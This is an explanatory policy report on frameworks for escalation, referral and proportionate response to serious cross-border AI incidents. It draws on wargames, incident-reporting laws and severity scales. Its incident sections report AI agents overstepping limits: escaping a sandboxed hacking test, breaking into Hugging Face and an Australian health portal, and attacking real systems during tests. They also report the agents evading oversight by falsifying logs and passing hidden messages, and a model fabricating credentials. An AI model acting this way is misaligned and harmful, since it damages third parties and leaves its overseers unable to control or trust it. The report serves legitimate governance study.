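# Escalation and Proportionate Response in Serious AI Incidents

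## The problem, the terms and an example case

An escalation and proportionality framework is an agreement, made before a crisis, on which events count as serious and what the parties may do about them. In AI, it covers serious incidents, in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm grave enough to need a government's attention. Parts of the framework can be in national law, in a company's incident plan and in an understanding between two governments. People who may not trust each other have to agree to it, and it has to work during a crisis, when they trust each other less than usual.

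The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. But shortly before their November talks, the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still quoted an investor who wondered whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer on each side.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when nobody has settled these questions in advance. It reports on an invented crisis that was run four times at RAND, an American research organisation. Players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on security. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and critical infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody could tell them who was responsible. If it was China, they said, the attack was an act of war,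 and the response should also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, and they could not work closely with China while mobilising against it.

The players came to want a detailed plan written before the crisis. They also looked for "no-regret" steps, worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials, so the games are better evidence of which choices are hard than of how a real cabinet would make them.

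In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect it to become harder to tell who is to blame for an incident. They argue that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very difficult to trace, or produce disinformation that hides the culprit. The threat of retaliation, on which much of defence policy rests, may also have no effect on an uncontrolled AI.

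### Two meanings of "escalate"

In writing about AI incidents, "escalate" can mean referring a problem to someone more senior, as when an engineer takes a fault she cannot fix to a manager, or intensifying a conflict, as when a general bombs a city that earlier raids had spared. Confusing the two matters more here than elsewhere, because passing news upward quickly is one of the main ways to stop a conflict from growing. A minister who hears that an incident "has escalated" could reasonably choose the wrong plan.

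From here on, escalation means only an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict between states. Passing an incident up a reporting chain, from developer to regulator to another government, is called referral.

Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described such a chain in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). Each government first needs a domestic system that requires the big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A threshold is the stated level of harm or type of event at which a duty or a response begins. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides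 to focus instead on serious physical or economic damage. An agent that gains unauthorised access to a ministry's website but does no damage would cross Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

### How conflicts escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, counts an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only when at least one participant believes the increase has crossed a significant line. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, uses the same definition.

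An act can be an escalation even if only one participant sees a line being crossed. In 1995, late in its air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, NATO fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of this new weapon as a major escalation. Sometimes the line does not exist until someone crosses it. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, after decades of study American analysts still could not say with certainty how their own government would react if someone deliberately destroyed its satellites. There is similar uncertainty about AI. Generous and colleagues find it unclear where governments' red lines lie, and ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. Much of the value of a framework comes from writing down some of these private lines as thresholds.

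Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense by introducing new kinds of weapons or targets, as when the United States sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in December 1972. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict geographically, as when Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel during the Gulf War of 1991. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) defines "horizontal" more broadly, as a move into another place, time or domain, so trade sanctions in response to a cyberattack could count. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that a computer-network attack could be vertical, horizontal and political escalation at once. The study uses "political" to mean a change in a side's aims or a loosening of its restraints.

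For anyone who has to manage a crisis, it matters more how the escalation came about.

Escalation is deliberate when one side chooses it, as Germany did in 1917 when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of crippling Britain's war economy. The decision drew the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the act crosses the other side's line. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent its army. Beijing had tried to announce its intention, but did so too subtly and didn't realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long placed China's line at the Yalu River, on its border with Korea. Later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, which the UN forces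 had crossed well before they neared the river.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Deterrence, whether by threatening punishment or by denying gains, works on a government that is weighing whether to escalate. A government that doesn't realize it faces that choice needs information first, because deterrence won't affect it until then. Preventing accidents requires reliable machines, competent operators and clear orders. One remedy can also undermine another. Measures to deter a deliberate attack may raise the chance of an accident, and gestures meant to clear up misunderstandings may persuade an opponent that it can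 push harder.

Unintended agent action, meaning harm done by AI agents that went beyond what their operator intended, is closest to accidental escalation, since it begins far from any centre of command. But the injured government may presume it was deliberate. Mazarr and colleagues warn that a state is more likely than not to do so when one of its lines is crossed, especially in a war or an intense crisis. It may then deliberately escalate in response to an accident, which is roughly what happened over London and Berlin. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that "you cannot fall up a ladder", so the image of a ladder of escalation, which the strategist Herman Kahn made popular in 1965, hides this danger.

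### Three measures of proportionality

Proportionality requires that a response be no greater than the injury or the purpose justifies. International law applies it in three settings, with a different measure in each.

- In self-defence, a state that has suffered an armed attack (a use of force grave enough to permit self-defence) may take only measures that are proportional to the attack and necessary to respond to it, a rule of the International Court of Justice that Judge Rosalyn Higgins recalled in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996).
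- Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop and repair a breach, must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", in the words of the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*.
- During a war, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state the rule, nobody may launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

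The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also applies the wartime rule to cyberattacks. That rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, regardless of the size of the injury that started the quarrel. A minister who promises a "proportionate" reply therefore says very little without specifying what the reply will be proportionate to. Even then the answer will be rough. According to the commentary that the United Nations publishes with Article 51, nobody can determine precisely what is proportionate, in self-defence or elsewhere.

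Strategists also use the word "proportionate", but more loosely than lawyers do. Mazarr and colleagues list 15 questions for judging how escalatory a policy option is. One is whether the option departs from a proportional tit-for-tat exchange, which depends on what the rival has come to expect. A response can therefore be legally proportionate and still look to the rival like a large escalation.

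### The parties and the steps

Most cross-border incidents involve four parties. The harmed government has the victims and the damaged machines. The government from whose territory the harm came has legal power over the servers and companies there. The developer built the model and probably understands it best. The operator deployed the agents, and may be a company, a ministry, a criminal gang or a hobbyist. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that the bots that broke into an Australian government data portal were its own, and it had also built the model.

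No single party holds all the evidence. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's games expected the US government to depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks to learn what an AI had done. The players also noted that most people who can analyse an AI work in the private sector.

An official or a developer's incident team would meet the decisions in roughly this order:

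1. Grade the incident. The team gives it a severity level, a grade on a fixed scale that says how grave it is.
2. Warn. The developer refers the incident to its regulator, and past an agreed threshold the government tells its counterpart abroad, ideally over an incident channel, a standing line by which two governments warn each other of AI incidents.
3. Attribute. Attribution is the finding of who caused the incident, from the machine and the model to the operator and the state. It comes with a confidence, meaning how probable the investigators think it is. They have to allow for a false flag, an attack arranged to look like the work of someone else.
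4. Check the law. Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats, is open to any government at any time. Countermeasures and force need a legal justification.
5. Choose a response. A response ladder sets out the possible responses in order from mildest to gravest. Somewhere along it lie firebreaks, widely recognised lines between kinds of conflict that states hesitate to cross, the first use of nuclear weapons being the plainest.
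6. Test the plan. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that each put fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing a simulated crisis.

A real crisis will not follow the numbered levels. If a warning is delayed until attribution is finished, it will come too late to calm anyone. Testing should take place during a quiet period, long before there is an incident to grade.

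### The hospital case

The hospital case is invented. It is based on a remark by Chan, who told VOA that the United States and China would likely focus on incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The invented incident is larger and involves two countries identified by letters.

AI agents disable systems at 40 hospitals in country B for nine hours. Three patients die, and the losses come to 60 million dollars. The agents' traffic comes from cloud servers in country A, and they run on a model built by a developer in A. A's government says it ordered nothing.

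The harm in this case is deliberately moderate. Three patients die, far fewer than the 26 people killed in RAND's game, where players were ready to speak of war if China turned out to be responsible. But no government could pass off three deaths as a technical fault.

B can identify the government on the other side and the developer, but not the operator. Several explanations fit all the facts B has. A company in A may have given its agents an ordinary task and lost control of them. A criminal from anywhere may have rented the servers. A's intelligence service may be responsible, in which case the denial is a lie, or a third state may have done it in the hope that B would blame A.

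A's denial does not help much either, since A would issue it whether or not it was true. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, saw the same difficulty between the United States and China. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

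## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed

Nobody has yet had to handle a real hospital case. But between September 2025 and September 2026, AI systems were involved in a series of incidents that crossed a border or could have caused a dispute between two governments. No deaths have been reported from any of them. The developers published their own accounts of most of these incidents, and the dates in those accounts often reflect poorly on the developers.

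### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

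Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic puts at 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm testing defences. Claude sometimes reported login details that it had made up.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how far it went. During that time it closed accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The public heard about it two months after the discovery, and a US House committee then asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic published few of the technical traces needed to check who was responsible.

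### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets, began in July 2026 as a test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an environment sealed off from the internet to contain the models.

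The agents got out. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in to get them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Nobody at OpenAI intended this, but the company had several chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server and took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response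 did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company had failed to refer the problem to them properly, even though no border or rival government slowed communication.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and had taken credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories by the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up daily totals to reach 17,613 separate actions.

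Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. A government that expects to investigate an AI incident quickly would benefit from having such a model ready.

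On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. It did so as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered partly by luck that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network. That activity had played no part in the attack, but while following it up, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after it had shut the agents out. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026) and later brought in outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI evaluation group METR.

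Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Governments did little more. On 23 July two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the intrusion, so the incident can't have inspired it. The bill's reporting duty would also exclude events during structured testing, which is where this incident began. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, published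 a notice about the opportunities and risks of AI agents. It described the incident as testing by OpenAI that had demonstrated advanced techniques.

### The Australian health data portal

When the directorate published that notice, the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had been inside one of its systems on 18 June. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. This was an ordinary research task, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been taking a hacking test.

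The agent was refused some of the information it asked for and worked around the restriction. It reached the infrastructure behind a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it opened public and non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that the AI had "scaled the fence". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026).

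TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while investigating misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI told Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia took five more days to inform the Signals Directorate. Better monitoring might have shortened the 54 days, and OpenAI could have avoided the 30-day delay that followed with a phone call.

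Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay and the mailbox. The government warned of legal consequences. It also began a task force investigation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Investigators had to find out whether the agent had entered three other government sites, one federal and two state. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that they also had to explain why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

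In public, the Australian government treated the incident as a dispute with a company. This was easy to do because the company had admitted responsibility, the harm was slight, and the company came from an allied country.

### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's competitors had similar accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

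In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

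The word "unintended" only partly fits these cases. The testers wanted the models to attack something, and the models did so competently, but they attacked the wrong target. The target's owner would see a purposeful attack and could not know that the attacker's instructions described a simulation. By the autumn, four of the largest American developers had admitted to an accident of this general kind. A government that finds AI agents in its networks now has good reason to consider a runaway test as an explanation. Unfortunately, a state that did send the agents can also blame a runaway test more believably than it could have a year earlier.

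### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the best-known story of 2026 for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The incident involved no break-in by an agent. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

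According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had made it and called off the operation.

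Everything public about the episode goes back to CNN's article, which relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, repeated CNN's account in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* and quoted Chinese experts who called for cooperation on AI safety.

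The cancelled boarding is fairly credible, because four people described it in some detail and the Pentagon did not deny it when given the chance. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is much weaker, because it is one source's opinion about what would have followed a boarding that never happened. War on the Rocks (2026) nevertheless states it as fact. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more careful, saying that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident and that the mistake could, in the wrong circumstances, have led to a broader conflict. It also cites CNN's sources as saying that comparable errors had happened before, which deserves more attention than the talk of war.

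### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the AI going | Harm intended? | Time until someone noticed | Time until the cause was known | Who told whom | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Yes | Anthropic noticed in mid-September | About ten days of investigation | Anthropic told victims and authorities, and the public two months later | A US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify |
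| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's testers | No | Hugging Face: under three days. OpenAI: eight days | Seven days after Hugging Face cut off the agents | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public; OpenAI then told Hugging Face | A bill in Congress; an Australian notice |
| Australian portal, June 2026 | OpenAI's research team | No | OpenAI: 54 days. Australia did not notice | OpenAI's review found the breach and its cause together | OpenAI emailed the agency after 30 more days | Protest to OpenAI, a task force, talk of legal consequences |
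| Claude, Meta and Google tests | The developers' testers | Not against real targets | Disclosures came from July to September 2026 | For Claude, Anthropic found a misconfigured test | Anthropic disclosed its cases; Meta and Google confirmed theirs | General concern |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | A US military analyst | No | Shortly before the planned boarding | The same check exposed the error | Anonymous sources told CNN months later | The US called off the boarding; the Pentagon would not discuss it |

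GTG-1002 was the only case in which someone set out to harm a real victim. This doesn't show that deliberate attacks are rare, because the list includes only what companies and anonymous officials chose to reveal, and spies have much less reason than developers to disclose what they did.

Victims and developers were good at noticing different things. Hugging Face detected the intruders within days because they were damaging its systems, but it couldn't tell who they were. OpenAI had the means to identify them but didn't know for more than a week that there was anything to look for. Once the two companies shared what they knew, they identified the intruders in less than a day. In the Australian case the victim noticed nothing, so everything depended on the developer's records and its willingness to report what it found.

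In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its breach on the same day that it found the evidence. A few weeks later, it took a month to tell Australia about an older and smaller breach. Perhaps that breach seemed less urgent, or perhaps nobody had decided who should call a foreign government. The Hugging Face case shows that the company could move fast, so a framework that sets a deadline for such warnings would require something it had already done once.

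The governments responded mildly, with a summons to testify, a bill, a protest and an investigation. The summer's incidents may also have helped advance the US-Chinese incident channel, but they did not start the talks behind it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the two presidents had already discussed an official dialogue on AI in May.

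This restraint is not very reassuring, because none of these governments had to choose a response, in public and under pressure, to serious harm from an unknown source. By the time politicians reacted to the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins, OpenAI had said that the agents were its own. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had named a culprit before the public knew about the crime.

### If the victim had been a rival

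If the boarding of the Chinese ship had gone ahead, China would have known immediately who did it. It would have been wrong only about the reason, and it might well have refused to believe that a chatbot was to blame. A breach like the Australian one would have left China confused for longer. If it had found the same agent in one of its own statistics portals in late June, OpenAI could not have explained the intrusion until August. But governments are used to finding foreign spies in their files, and a few tables of health spending would not justify a crisis.

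The Hugging Face intrusion would have been the hardest incident to interpret if the same agents had broken into a large Chinese cloud platform on the same dates. On 13 July, the platform's engineers would have shut out an attacker that had taken thousands of actions over a weekend, stolen credentials, copied private code and tampered with logs to hide what it had done. They would have found the name of an American company's server in their records. To them, the intrusion would have looked like GTG-1002 with the countries reversed, and they would have taken the falsified logs as strong evidence that the attacker knew it was doing wrong.

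Beijing would presumably have asked Washington for an explanation. Washington would have sincerely denied everything, and so would OpenAI, which did not know for another week what its agents had done. Both denials would then have proved false. If OpenAI had come forward on 21 July and said that a test had gone wrong, its explanation would have sounded like a story an intelligence agency had invented after getting caught.

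OpenAI also might well have failed to work it out by then. Its investigators confirmed their suspicion because Hugging Face told them which credentials it had replaced and what it had found in its records. A Chinese operator would have had to give that information to the American company it suspected, in the middle of a crisis, and its government would probably have forbidden the disclosure.

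## Defining a serious incident and grading it

Whether an incident counts as serious depends on the jurisdiction. For a European regulator, one death is enough. California's thresholds are usually quoted as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Chinese officials consider, among other things, the financial loss in yuan. If two rival governments agree on a threshold for comparing assessments in a crisis, it will probably borrow from these rules, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

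### What the laws in force count

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

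The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the ones the Act regulates most strictly, to report such incidents to the national authority. The time limit runs from the moment the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
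- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for anything else.

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the harm or, after a death, as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could spoil the evidence.

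These duties have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they bind almost nobody yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems listed by their use, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which provider could be in breach of Article 73. Even then, if the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, the EU AI Act will require a report only about fundamental rights. A death would fall under the medical-device rules.

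Most of the models behind the incidents of 2026 were general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty under the Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code's deadlines are no shorter than those of Article 73, with one exception. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach if they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. This covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

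The European Commission has published reporting templates for both duties. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft does not cover general-purpose models. The Commission published a template for those models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

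California's Senate Bill 53, also of 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Four things count as a critical safety incident:

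- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The figures of 50 casualties and a billion dollars in California's law come from its definition of a catastrophic risk. A single injury is enough for an incident to count if a developer has lost control of a model, and deception can count without any injury. The law is therefore less permissive than those figures suggest, but it links most harms to a particular cause. Applying the EU definition requires knowing what happened to the victims, while applying California's also requires knowing how it happened,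 which can take much longer to find out.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has no reporting duty to enforce, so it can use broader terms. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and this includes near misses. The OECD's incident monitor also distinguishes between ordinary incidents, serious incidents and an "AI disaster", which disrupts society on a large scale.

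China has a severity scale for network incidents in general but no separate one for AI. Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force in November 2025 set four levels, from "general" to "particularly major". The grade depends on factors such as downtime, the number of people affected, leaked data and financial losses. Direct losses above 100 million yuan (around 14 million dollars) put an incident in the top level. Operators of critical infrastructure must report any incident above the bottom level within one hour.

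### Scales that AI could borrow

A definition separates serious incidents from the rest. A scale also ranks them by severity, which helps a government decide how many people to alert.

The US government's cyber incident schema, published in 2016, runs from level 0 (baseline) to level 5 (emergency). The government treats incidents at level 3 or above as significant and coordinates its response to them across agencies. A level 3 incident is likely to have a "demonstrable" impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a "significant" one. A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The word "likely" is useful because it lets an official grade an incident before the damage is complete. But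 the distinction between demonstrable and significant depends heavily on the judgment of the official on duty.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses six categories, numbered in the opposite direction from the American levels. Category 1 is a national emergency, meaning a sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 6 is an incident that affects an individual. An American official could therefore mistake a British category 1 incident for a minor one. Since this confusion is possible even between close allies who share a language, two rivals should probably agree on how to describe each grade in words before they agree on numbers.

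The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, uses numerical thresholds to grade incidents. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as affecting more than 10 per cent of clients or more than 100,000 of them, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting two or more member states, or costing more than 100,000 euros. Nobody has to identify an attacker. A bank also has to add up incidents with the same root cause over six months and grade the total.

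The World Health Organization's rules combine a list with a short test. Countries must report even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS. For any other event, a national official asks whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, even if the cause is still unknown. Governments that distrust each other have accepted these rules, which look closer than any other available model to what a cross-border AI agreement needs.

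More grades are not always better. The main humanitarian agencies once sorted disasters into three levels, but in 2018 they replaced these with a yes-or-no decision on whether to mobilise the whole system.

### Eight gates

Gomez and colleagues, a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, designed a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They drew 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries, then narrowed them to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria to an incident in order. The result is an "escalation" (here, a referral to other governments), an alert that gives other countries information or support, or dismissal.

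1. Was AI a cause? The assessor also records a confidence of high, medium or low. A doubtful incident stays in while someone looks for better evidence. It drops out only if the assessor is reasonably sure that AI had no part in it.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military and national-security uses. The framework proposes to leave out nothing.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of these means referral at once, with no need for proven harm.
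4. Is it part of a pattern? The assessor looks for earlier incidents with a common root cause. The window is about 30 days if they involve the same model or component, 60 if they arose from a similar use or group of users, and 90 if different models showed the same behaviour. If there is a match, the assessor grades the cluster as one incident.
5. How bad is the harm? It has to fall into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to democratic norms. Each category has a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which the team took from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A 4 or 5 in any category means referral.
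6. Does it cross borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means referral. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if stopping it requires action abroad or if it cannot be undone. Other harm that is spreading across borders produces an alert.
7. Has it done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? This covers an incident that is over but leaves, say, a shared system beyond repair.
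8. Was it a near miss? If the harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same fault could affect other developers or countries, the result is an alert.

For the seventh gate, the team proposes a number, D, for the share of the harm that is irreversible. It runs from 0 (everything recoverable) to 1 (nothing recoverable), and the assessor estimates it separately for stopping the incident, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. The total damage is then (C × N × D) + R, where C is the cost for each victim, N the number of victims and R the cost of reaching a new normal. Because nobody knows D on the first day, the assessor starts with the worst value that the early reports allow and lowers it later. Starting with too low a grade can cause responders to miss chances to act that they won't get again.

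### The test on ten incidents

The team then applied the gates to ten documented incidents and varied the facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to a referral, two led to an alert, and three were discarded.

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's spying with Claude Code | Refer | Severity 4 at gate 5 |
| Thousands of users making sexualised images of real people, including children, with xAI's Grok | Refer | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions, gate 6 |
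| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss, gate 8 |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Refer | Harm crossing borders, gate 6 |
| A coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | Hazard, gate 8 |
| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement, gate 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use, gate 2 |
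| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause, gate 1 |
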